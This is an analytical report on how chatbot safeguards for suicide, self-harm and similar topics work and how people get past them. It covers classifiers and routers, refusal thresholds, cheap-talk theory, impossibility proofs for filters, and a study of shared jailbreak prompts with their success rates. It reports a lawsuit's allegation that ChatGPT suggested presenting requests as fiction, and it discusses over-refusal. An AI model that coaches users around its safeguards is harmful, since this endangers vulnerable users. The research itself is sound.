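# How publicly shared advice gets around chatbot safeguards on sensitive topics, and what this means for content filtering

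## What the safeguards are and what counts as getting around them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers written messages using a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. People use chatbots for homework and recipes, and some also tell them things they have told nobody else. Up to one in eight American adolescents turn to chatbots to fill a gap in mental health care, according to data cited in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held with AI companies and clinicians.

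Chatbot companies build in safeguards, which are measures meant to keep a chatbot from giving harmful help. A company can train them into the model or add them around it. Safeguards matter most on sensitive topics such as suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, drugs, violence and sex, where the same answer may help one person and endanger another. People openly share advice on getting past safeguards, and many others get past them without any advice. How well filtering can work under these conditions, and how much it burdens everyone else, depends first on what does the filtering.

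### Where a safeguard can sit

Someone who asks a chatbot "How many painkillers are too many?" could be a parent whose toddler has got into the medicine cupboard, a man with back pain, or a person thinking about suicide. Four kinds of safeguard can act on that message.

One safeguard is refusal trained into the model. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes the training as reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the process rewards the appropriate ones. Anthropic bases its definition of "appropriate" partly on feedback from people and partly on its own view of how Claude should behave. It also puts standing guidance in the system prompt, a set of instructions the model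 receives before the user's first message. Given the painkiller question, a model trained this way would probably repeat the limit on the packet, say whom to call if somebody has already taken more, and leave out anything that would help a person do harm. OpenAI calls this a safe completion, an answer that helps as far as is safe and omits the dangerous detail.

Trained refusal is a learned tendency rather than a list of forbidden questions, so it varies with the wording and with what came earlier in the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that parts of the training may degrade in long exchanges, so a model that first pointed to a hotline might, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. But earlier context can also help protect the user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to read an ordinary-looking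 request in light of earlier signs of distress, and using short notes to carry those signs from one conversation to the next. After an hour of talk about hopelessness, the painkiller question should get a different reply from the one the parent gets.

A classifier is a model, separate from the chatbot and usually smaller, that scores a message or an answer for risk. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that the company's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. The response to a high score varies widely. On Claude, a banner with helplines may appear while the chatbot keeps answering. Anthropic also describes adding instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation, which steers the reply without the user seeing why, and, in a narrow set of cases, stopping the reply altogether. OpenAI automatically blocks answers that its classifiers flag as breaking the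 model's safety training, and does so more strictly for minors and people who have not logged in.

Detecting harmful content and intervening are separate functions, and a company can build a system that does the first without the second. In the case of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family sued OpenAI after his suicide, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. The chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but the distinction between detection and intervention doesn't depend on whether a court accepts them.

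A router decides which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI announced one that would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through the context before they reply. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that, in the company's tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better. If the person asking about painkillers had just written that they could see no way forward, the router could pass the question to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Because the router depends on detecting distress, errors in detection also cause errors in routing.

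Finally, some safeguards apply to the user's account. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay, risky viral challenges and extreme dieting. Adults can turn it on. It is on by default for teen accounts, and teenagers cannot turn it off. ChatGPT may move an account to the teen version based only on a predicted age. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be 18 or over. A classifier flags conversations in which a user gives a younger age, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

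The account level is also where human reviewers get involved. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, describes how trained reviewers read a flagged conversation along with its context and the account's pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user, and a ban may extend to the user's other accounts and attempts to open new ones. Users can appeal. None of this would normally apply to an adult who asked the painkiller question. If a teenager asked it, a linked parent might get an alert if the system and its reviewers saw signs of acute distress.

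The safeguards operate in a different order from the one above. Account settings apply before the user types anything, the router picks a model, the model writes a reply, and classifiers may scan both the message and the reply. Not every company uses all four. Saltz and Leibowicz, comparing public policies as of February 2026, found that Google's Gemini redirects users it classifies as high-risk to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, whereas ChatGPT continues and may offer grounding exercises. They found no public policy on self-harm for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The same sentence can therefore be refused by one product and get a long sympathetic reply from another, so a claim to have got around "the safeguards" may hold for only some products.

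### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier returns a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which the safeguard acts. In the sample output in OpenAI's developer documentation, one text scores 0.95 for hate and 0.08 for self-harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the painkiller question scores 0.3, nothing happens when the threshold is 0.5, but when it is 0.2, a helpline banner appears for both the worried parent and the person who needs it.

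A false positive is a harmless message that the safeguard treats as risky. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that when its writer asked Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strict filters, "What is protein?" in June 2026, the system switched him to a lesser model. The question later got a normal answer. A false negative is a risky message that the safeguard treats as harmless. For example, a student might write, in a joking tone but meaning it, that they won't be around for the exams anyway, and the chatbot might reply with a revision timetable. OpenAI says that in most cases where ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, the classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. The company was adjusting its thresholds in response.

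Adjusting a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only a classifier that better separates risky texts from harmless ones reduces both, and on self-harm that separation is far from perfect. OpenAI published a measure called the area under the precision-recall curve for its moderation classifier. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are risky, recall is the share of risky texts that the classifier flags, and the curve shows how one falls as the other rises when the threshold moves. A perfect classifier scores 1. On text, OpenAI's scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.826 for expressions of intent to self-harm and 0.673 for self-harm instructions, the category where a miss could do the most damage. This ranking is only rough, because the measure also depends on how common each category is in the test data.

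How low a safeguard's threshold can be set depends on what the safeguard does when triggered. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. That is reasonable for a banner that the user can dismiss and that then does not reappear for about two hours, but it would be much harder to defend if every false positive ended the conversation.

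Over-refusal is refusing or diluting an answer to a harmless request, such as giving only a hotline number to a pupil who asks why Romeo and Juliet die at the end of the play. It overlaps with the false positive, but either can happen without the other. A classifier can wrongly flag the pupil's question and merely add a banner above a good answer. A model can also refuse the question with no classifier involved, because its training made it refuse too readily.

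Anthropic tests for this by sorting requests about suicide and self-harm into clearly concerning ones, benign ones such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones, including fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. In the company's own tests on artificial messages, Claude Opus 4.5, which has since had several successors, responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly concerning single messages and refused 0.075% of the benign ones. Anthropic gave no comparable rate for the ambiguous requests, which are harder to handle and are where workarounds are found.

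### What counts as a workaround

A workaround is a way of asking that gets an answer the safeguard is meant to withhold. It is more commonly called a jailbreak, which *RICoTA* (2025) notes was originally a technical term for getting around the restrictions on a private system. Following earlier research, *RICoTA* defines jailbreaking a chatbot as strategically manipulating the input to outsmart its safeguards. In the narrow sense, a jailbreak prompt is a ready-made text written to make a chatbot ignore its rules. *Do Anything Now* (2023) analysed 1,405 of these prompts and grouped them by similarity of wording. Many workarounds are simpler, and "strategic" describes them less well. The user changes the apparent purpose of the question, or who it seems to be for, in a sentence or less of ordinary language.

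Companies forbid getting around safeguards in any form. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) effective from 20 November 2026 lists "circumventing our safeguards" as a prohibited use, alongside facilitating suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. As written, the rule applies to hobbyists as well as would-be attackers, and the policy warns that users who break it may lose access.

Three things look like workarounds and are not.

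Some honest requests get answers without getting around a safeguard. When a nurse asks about dangerous doses, explains why, and gets an answer, the safeguard has worked as intended. When a person in crisis asks directly and gets an answer that the chatbot should have withheld, that is a false negative, and the fault lies wholly with the system. Neither person changed how they asked in order to get through. Cases where safeguards weaken slowly over a long conversation are harder to classify. Saltz and Leibowicz describe users who gradually get a model to stop following its rules, which is a workaround, but a user can also reach the same result without trying to.

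Evading an age check is different from disguising a question. A fourteen-year-old who enters a false date of birth changes which safeguards apply to the account and can then ask everything openly. Saltz and Leibowicz note that underage users can often misstate their age and that it is hard to check age reliably without demanding proof of identity. Filters that interpret messages better help with this problem only to the extent that the messages reveal the user's age.

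People can also switch to a model that has no safeguards or has them turned off. Meta supplies a safety classifier, Llama Guard, for use with its Llama models, but developers who build on those models decide whether to enable such protections. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for a product without a filter has not got around any safeguard. Improving ChatGPT's filter would not reach that person either, which limits what any single company's filtering can achieve.

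### How people learn workarounds

Some people learn workarounds from shared guidance, which is advice that others have published in forums, chat groups, prompt collections or videos. It includes jailbreak prompts and general tips. In the user study *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 41 of the participants in the "Expert" groups (95.3%) imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree, often using the same keywords. The chatbots of that time are no longer in use, but people probably still copy prompts.

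Others find a workaround by trial and error, rephrasing a refused request a few times until the chatbot answers. This takes no technical skill and no contact with anyone else. They may not think of it as getting around a safeguard, since people often rephrase questions to chatbots for innocent reasons.

The remaining source of advice is the chatbot itself. Some participants in *Don't Listen To Me* asked a chatbot to help write the prompt, and the resulting prompts worked about as well as others of the same pattern. A chatbot can also offer this help unasked. The lawsuit described in eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* alleges that Raine got past ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting his requests as fiction, and that ChatGPT had suggested doing so. This is easy to believe, because a refusal that explains which purposes would be acceptable also shows the user which purpose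 to claim.

Taking down forum posts and videos would affect only people who learn from shared guidance. The other two routes happen entirely within the conversation, where only the company that runs the chatbot can intervene.

### Who uses them

Curious people were the first to get around chatbot safeguards, or at least the most vocal about it. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who deliberately pushed language models into producing content they should not, soon after chatbots became widely available in late 2022. The interviewees had varied backgrounds and jobs, and professional teams for this kind of testing barely existed at the time. Someone like this may want to see whether they can get a forbidden answer and hardly care about the answer itself.

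Adult fiction writers want sensitive content for their work. A novel may need a suicide, a murder or a sex scene, and filters tend to flag all three. Anthropic's classifier is designed to flag fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm as well as apparent real ones, although on Claude this only triggers the banner. Writers complicate any definition of getting around safeguards because a novelist who says a question is for a novel is telling the truth, while someone else may use the same explanation as a disguise.

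People in crisis sometimes want the responses that safeguards block. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by a writer who, during a period of active suicidal thoughts, got past a chatbot's safeguards by hiding why he was asking. They warn that cutting off the conversation may in effect abandon a user at the worst moment, which could itself be harmful. Penalties make little sense for this group, since suspending an account would have the same effect for longer.

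Bans, human review and blocks on new accounts mainly target people who mean to harm others. OpenAI says its hard cases include sophisticated attempts to evade safeguards and users who repeatedly try to misuse its services. It may tell the police about an imminent threat to others, but as of August 2025 it did not refer self-harm cases to them, citing privacy.

A single person can belong to more than one of these groups and can move between them while using the same account. Saltz and Leibowicz report that clinicians see suicidal risk as rising and falling, sometimes within one conversation. Someone may open a chat to work on a short story and, an hour later, be asking for themselves rather than for a character.

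## Theory: why a filter that reads text cannot settle who is asking or why

A nurse checking a patient's prescriptions, a novelist who needs a believable accident and a person thinking about suicide each open a new chat and type "Which common medicines are dangerous to take together?" The third person may be looking for a way to die. A filter that receives only the text gets the same input three times, so it has to treat all three people alike. Blocking the question fails the nurse and the novelist, while allowing it may fail the third person. Randomizing the filter's decisions wouldn't help, because each asker would face the same odds of a refusal.

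A larger classifier or more training data wouldn't help either. Both can improve how well a filter interprets a message, but the message doesn't contain the facts needed to settle who is asking or why.

People who build safety tests for chatbots use this. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) describes a benchmark of 1,936 pairs, each combining an instruction with a user profile. To make a harmful instruction benign, the researchers kept its wording and replaced the profile with a general one, such as a healthy adult man with no criminal record. The codebook for human annotators in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has an "ambiguous" label for requests that could reasonably be benign or malicious depending on context. Computer security has the same difficulty, since scanning code for weaknesses may be a routine check or the start of a break-in. Linder, Segal and colleagues conclude in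 *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) that nobody can reliably deduce a user's true intent from the request alone.

A text filter can at most respond to the mix of people who send a given message.

### When refusing costs less than answering

Let p be the chance that whoever sent the question is at risk, meaning that a full answer would help them do harm to themselves or others. Let B be the cost of refusing a harmless asker and H the cost of giving a full answer to someone at risk. Assume for now that a correct decision costs nothing. Refusing then has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because it only does damage when the asker is harmless. Answering has an expected cost of pH. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

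pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B/(B + H).

If one harmful answer is as bad as a hundred needless refusals, then H = 100B and the limit is 1/101, or about 1%. A company that set the ratio at ten would refuse only above about 9%, and one that set it at a thousand would refuse above about 0.1%. This ratio can't be measured, so two people can agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether it is too strict, because they weigh a nurse's frustration against a teenager's death differently.

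The value of p depends on who uses the service as well as on the wording of the question. For the medicines question, p is probably lower on a hospital's internal assistant than on a companion app popular with teenagers, so a refusal that is sensible on the app can be pointless on the hospital's assistant.

Assuming that correct decisions do no harm makes refusal look better than it is. Saltz and Leibowicz warned that cutting off a person in crisis may itself do harm. If refusing someone at risk does harm C, the limit rises to B/(B + H − C). If H = 100B and C is half of H, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%. If a bare refusal did as much harm as the answer, the limit would reach 100% and refusing would never be the better choice.

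The preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) contains a related calculation. If an adversary accounts for a share α of all uses, gets a forbidden answer past the safeguard with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time it succeeds, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the safeguard errs on ordinary messages. This corresponds to the pH side of the refusal rule, with σ included because a workaround doesn't always succeed. The calculation leaves out what people lose when the safeguard refuses them by mistake, which is the other side of the refusal rule.

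### A stated purpose is cheap talk

The nurse can add "I'm a nurse" to the question, but so can the novelist and the person at risk. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk because it takes no effort to send and affects the outcome only through how the listener responds.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such messages carry information, using the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and an employer who doesn't know it. In the first version, Sally would enjoy a demanding job if she is able and find it too stressful if she isn't. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can ask her. In the second, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim to be able either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

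The medicines question resembles the second example because everyone who wants the full answer has the same reason to state whatever purpose unlocks it. Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course: if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, the messages are uninformative in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

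Many conversations lie between the two examples. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's and found that the sender reports only a broad range that contains the truth. Farrell and Rabin conclude that talk can still convey something when the incentive to lie is limited. This matters for people in crisis, who don't all want the same thing from a chatbot. Someone who wants support has good reason to describe their state honestly, while someone who wants the dangerous detail has good reason to hide it, at least if they expect honesty to bring a refusal.

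Claims can become informative when they are hard to fake. A hospital login would separate the nurse from the others better than the word "nurse", because most people can't get one. Without such a credential, a chatbot can still ask questions. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a published rulebook for its models, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about a user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This helps when an honest user has written carelessly, but a dishonest user can lie in the reply as easily as in the first message.

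Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people lie less than the theory predicts, so a stated purpose has some value in practice, even though in strict theory it should already be worthless. Most people who say they are writing a novel probably are. A safeguard that takes this claim into account benefits because few people at risk have thought of making it, but shared guidance erodes that benefit.

Suppose 1,000 people a month use a particular framing (a way of presenting the purpose of a question), and one of them is at risk. With H = 100B, answering all of them does 100B of harm and refusing all of them loses 999B of benefit, so the chatbot should answer. Then somebody publishes the framing as a trick, and the at-risk share rises to 1 in 50, or 20 of every 1,000 users. Answering now does 2,000B of harm and refusing loses 980B of benefit, so the chatbot should refuse, even though 49 of every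 50 people it refuses are harmless. Those people are still writing novels, but they lose the answer because a few others have learned to use the same framing.

With the same 999 harmless users, the rule switches to favouring refusal once the number of users at risk grows from one to ten.

Publication does not always raise the risky share, though, because people who copy a framing out of curiosity may be harmless. If 5,000 curious people and five people at risk adopt a published framing, p stays near 1 in 1,000 and the chatbot should go on answering. A post's view count is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the framing has become. A company needs to know who adopted it, which it cannot determine from the text of the messages.

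One response is to ignore the stated purpose. Linder and colleagues show why this is attractive. Three leading models refused a request with one preamble and carried it out with another, although the requested actions were identical. A rule that reacts to an openly malicious preamble mainly catches people who don't bother to hide their intentions. In Linder and colleagues' framework, experts instead judge the technical substance of a request on five properties. Two concern harm, namely how much of an attack the answer would perform and how bad that attack would be. Another two concern benefit, namely how much the answer would help a defender and how often legitimate users ask for it. The fifth, technical complexity, affects both harm and benefit, since a difficult answer adds more to what the asker could do alone.

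These properties are similar to H, B and p. How often legitimate users ask is the closest quantity to 1 − p that an expert can estimate without knowing who sent the message. Linder and colleagues present the result as organised expert judgment rather than measurement, and concede that someone can make each request look minor by splitting a task across several.

Judging a request by its substance is also different from judging it by its vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) describes models refusing legitimate defenders more often when their messages contained words associated with attacks, even with explicit authorisation. For the medicines question, judging by substance would mean asking what an answer adds to the information printed on the packet. This is easier to determine than who is asking, but the result is the same for the nurse and the person at risk.

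### Rare risks and false alarms

So far, p has been the share of risky people among those who send one particular text. A classifier screens all messages, and only a tiny share of them, called the base rate, are actually risky.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, or 500 in every million. Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 95% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500. It would raise 475 true alarms and 9,995 false ones, and miss 25 risky messages. Only about one alarm in 22 would be true, even though the classifier is right at least 95% of the time on both kinds of message.

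The false-positive rate makes most of the difference:

| False-positive rate (illustrative) | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 475 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 3 |
| 1% | 475 | 9,995 | about 1 in 22 |
| 3% | 475 | about 30,000 | about 1 in 64 |

The rows represent classifiers of different quality. Moving the threshold of a single classifier would also change the number of true alarms. At this base rate, half of the alarms would be true only if the classifier flagged fewer than one in 2,000 harmless messages, a false-positive rate below 0.05%.

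In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, the same illustrative classifier would find 95 of the 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be true.

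OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, and that because the events are so rare, small differences in measurement can shift the numbers significantly. If two in every 10,000 harmless messages were wrongly counted, they would make up about 200 of the estimated 500 messages per million.

Under the refusal rule with H = 100B, a classifier with 21 false alarms for every true one could still justify refusing the messages it flags. About 4.5% of those messages are risky, well above the 1% limit. Even the classifier in the bottom row, at 1.6%, would exceed the limit.

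That conclusion depends on what "risky" means. OpenAI counted messages with signs of suicidal thinking, not requests for a method. Someone who writes that they can't see the point any more has revealed a risk without asking for anything a refusal could withhold. Suppose one in ten of the 475 true alarms concerns a request whose full answer could help someone do harm. Those requests would make up about 0.45% of all flagged messages, less than half the limit, so blanket refusal would no longer be worthwhile, even with the same classifier. The flag may still justify a helpline banner.

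Alarms are somewhat more likely to be correct when a system judges users instead of individual messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This definition is narrower than the one for messages, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. With the same illustrative error rates, a system that judged each user once a week would be right in about one alarm in eight. But it would have to judge the week's messages together. If it scored 100 messages from a harmless user separately, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it would have about a 63% chance of flagging that user at least once.

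### What the formal proofs add

A text filter fails on the three askers because it lacks a fact about the person. Computer scientists have proved that filtering also has limits when the rules concern only what a text means or does.

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues distinguish filters that look for patterns, such as words on a fixed list, from filters that judge meaning. Their first result concerns answers that describe computer programs. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permissible. The theorem assumes an idealised computer with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't technically apply to real systems, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the practical problem is also hard.

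Their second result covers answers of limited length, so it applies more closely to actual chatbots. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way a user specifies, that a rewritten answer counts as forbidden if the user can recover forbidden content from it, and that the filter doesn't know what the user can recover. A filter on answers that respects these conditions must allow everything or nothing. As with the three askers, the verdict depends on a fact about the recipient. Glukhov and colleagues note that models in 2023 often made mistakes when following such instructions, so the first assumption held imperfectly. It probably holds more often for newer models.

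They add that a knowledgeable user can sometimes assemble forbidden material from answers that are each permissible, which defeats even a pattern filter. The user must know how to combine the answers, and someone who knows that may not need much help.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no filter that runs in a reasonable amount of computing time can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings, that innocent prompts are varied, and that there are cryptographic puzzles nobody can solve in less than a set amount of time. The assumption about speed is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the chatbot would cost about as much to run, and the company would then have to work out how to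 make the filter itself trustworthy.

Filtering the answer gives the filter more information, but Ball and colleagues also prove that, in some settings, even a filter with more computing power than the model cannot distinguish harmful answers from safe ones. This result again depends on cryptographic puzzles, and on harmfulness being hard to judge. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them have a similar limit.

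Ball and colleagues admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, and a reader could object that nobody would build one like it. They reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief used a seemingly contrived flaw to take more than 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum network. This history is a good reason not to promise perfect filters, but it doesn't show that the classifier on any particular chatbot fails often.

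Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from within the model, since outside filters cannot guarantee it. In their view, trained refusal has an advantage because it can use the model's full computing power. But it doesn't help with the medicines question when that is the only message in the chat, because even the most capable model would receive the same words from the nurse as from the person at risk.

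Amer and colleagues are the most careful of the three groups about what follows from such proofs. They show that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter for a rule exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rule forbids it. If no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

The theorem doesn't apply to real chatbots, because they have a maximum answer length and so a finite number of possible answers. Even where it applies, infinitely many texts can make up a negligible share of what people actually send and receive. Amer and colleagues prove that for any pattern of use, and any tolerated error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. But where no algorithm can decide the rule, no single procedure will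 produce such a filter from every finite collection of texts.

They also examine messages that lead a recipient to do something harmful. Their proof assumes a recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they state that it is not a theorem about persuasion. It does not show that chatbots cannot be made safe for vulnerable people.

All of these are worst-case results, so they show that failures exist but don't measure how often a filter fails in everyday use. Even if the average error rate is low, someone who searches for a filter's failures will find them much more often than the average user does. A person in distress who writes plainly can get a harmful answer without using cryptography, and a filter doesn't have to be perfect to stop that answer.

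Amer and colleagues define a rule as a fixed set of forbidden texts, whoever receives them, so the proofs address a different problem from that of the three askers. A perfect filter for the rule "never list dangerous combinations of medicines" would still leave the nurse without an answer. Amer and colleagues recognise that enforcing a rule is different from having the right rule, and they point out that withholding permitted information can also be dangerous.

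### Restricting the answer and looking beyond the text

Glukhov and colleagues suggest treating filtering as a security problem, with a risk that a company can manage but not eliminate. They mention access controls, user monitoring, and systems that give only pre-approved answers. The last would be reliable but would make a chatbot much like a printed leaflet.

A chatbot can also give a restricted answer, or safe completion, which falls between a full answer and a refusal, the only two options in the refusal rule. Suppose, again for illustration, that a harmless asker loses a tenth as much when the dangerous detail is left out as when the chatbot refuses, and that leaving it out reduces the harm to someone at risk to a twentieth of H. With H = 100B, the restricted answer is better than the full one once p exceeds about 0.1%, and better than refusing until p reaches about 15%.

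Once a framing is public and 20 of 1,000 users are at risk, the loss is 2,000B from a full answer, 980B from a refusal and 198B from a restricted answer. With a restricted answer, the 980 harmless users lose a little of the value instead of all of it, and the company no longer has to guess which users are telling the truth. The advantage shrinks if harmless users need the dangerous detail. A novelist can usually do without precise doses, but they may be the only part a nurse checking prescriptions needs.

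Information from outside the message can also help, because it changes p for some askers but not all. If one asker in 1,000 is at risk, and signs of distress earlier in a conversation are 20 times as common among people at risk as among harmless askers, then about 1 in 50 of those who show such signs are at risk. Among the others, the share is below 1 in 1,000, so they can be answered. Publishing a framing also raised the share to 1 in 50, but that increase counted against everyone who used the framing.

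OpenAI describes such signs as subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations, and calls detecting them a long-term challenge. A novelist who has spent an hour drafting a bleak chapter may show many of the same signs as a person in despair. Verified credentials avoid that ambiguity, but they require people to give up some privacy, and they exclude people who have a legitimate reason to ask but no credentials, such as a daughter managing her father's medicines.

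Even honest users may not supply the facts that matter. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Another language model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once with no information about the user and once with a detailed profile. Health care and finance professionals wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5 (safe). With one, the same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability.

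Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five personal facts to the questions. In one version they chose the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety, and in another the facts ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither version fully closed the gap. The study was exploratory, and they had not validated the scoring model against a large set of human ratings, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

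## Observation of online communities: how workarounds are shared and how long they last

Researchers can observe how people publish advice on wording prompts, even though a chatbot can't identify which users have adopted it. Forums, chat groups and prompt collections leave dated records of which account posted what, and anyone can test whether the posted prompts work on a chatbot.

Hobbyists were publishing jailbreak prompts within months of ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2023) described a small but growing number of them, including anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. One ran a website where visitors could add their own prompts, try other people's, and vote them up or down by how well they worked. He said the newsletter he started in February 2023 had several thousand followers by April. Newcomers could use the votes to pick a prompt that others had tested, and they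 needed no skill to use it.

### A year of shared prompts

The fullest record, *Do Anything Now* by Xinyue Shen and colleagues, covers December 2022 to December 2023. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit communities, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two public datasets. Most were ordinary, such as instructions to act as a translator, but 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreak prompts.

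To find these, the researchers relied mainly on users' own labels, counting a prompt if its author had tagged it as a jailbreak or posted it in a group devoted to jailbreaking. Three people then independently sorted a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 regular ones, and they agreed almost perfectly. Relying on labels works well for ready-made texts, but it probably misses most of the simpler advice, such as a comment about which purposes a chatbot tends to accept, because nobody labels comments like that.

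The jailbreak prompts came from 803 accounts, and 632 of these (79%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing. Another 28 accounts shared prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers, moving from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those came out. The 28 persistent accounts together posted only about 250 prompts, less than a fifth of the total, so banning them would not have stopped most of the sharing.

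Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts, but from September, websites that collect prompts supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues explain that users had begun to offer prompts on websites, packaged with a model and ready to use, and used the forums more to advertise them. Some of the change may also come from the choice of sources, since the data excludes any Discord server not selected for the study, however busy it became.

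Most groups of similarly worded prompts spread little. The researchers sorted the 1,405 prompts into 131 such groups, 91% of which contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared a small group's prompts on two sources over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days for the 11 larger groups. The researchers suggest that people copy and vary the prompts that work and drop the rest.

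Their own tests only partly support this. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the large groups obtained a forbidden answer 69% of the time, compared with 64% for a random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups. Sixteen of those 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time. An obscure prompt could therefore be as effective as a famous one, and a company that tracked only the famous ones would have missed it.

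A new type of prompt usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. But one group of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The people sharing these prompts had asked one another not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. A company that watches only public forums may learn of prompts like these months after people start using them.

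Recognising jailbreak prompts by their content is also difficult. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about one and a half times the length of regular prompts, but many harmless prompts are also long. Most were close in meaning to prompts for role-playing games, in which a user asks the chatbot to play a character. A filter that blocked every prompt of this type would also block people who only want to play a game.

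### How well the prompts worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 large groups. They combined each prompt with 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question instead of refusing or discussing the subject in general terms. The six models are long out of date, so all of these rates are historical.

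As a control, they also asked the questions without any jailbreak prompt. The results for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 vary greatly by subject:

| Subject of the question | Answered with no jailbreak prompt | Average over the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Physical harm | 11% | 60% | 100% |
| Health advice | 60% | 62% | 99% |
| Pornography | 77% | 84% | 99% |
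| Political lobbying | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| All 13 subjects | 41% | 69% | nearly 100% |

The prompts made a large difference on fraud and physical harm, where the model usually refused direct questions. The average prompt made almost no difference on health advice, and it reduced the number of answers on political lobbying because some prompts caused the model to refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. The overall average of 69% therefore covers both questions that the safeguards blocked and many that they didn't. The 13 subjects did not specifically include suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The closest was physical harm, where a typical shared prompt raised the chance of an answer more than fivefold.

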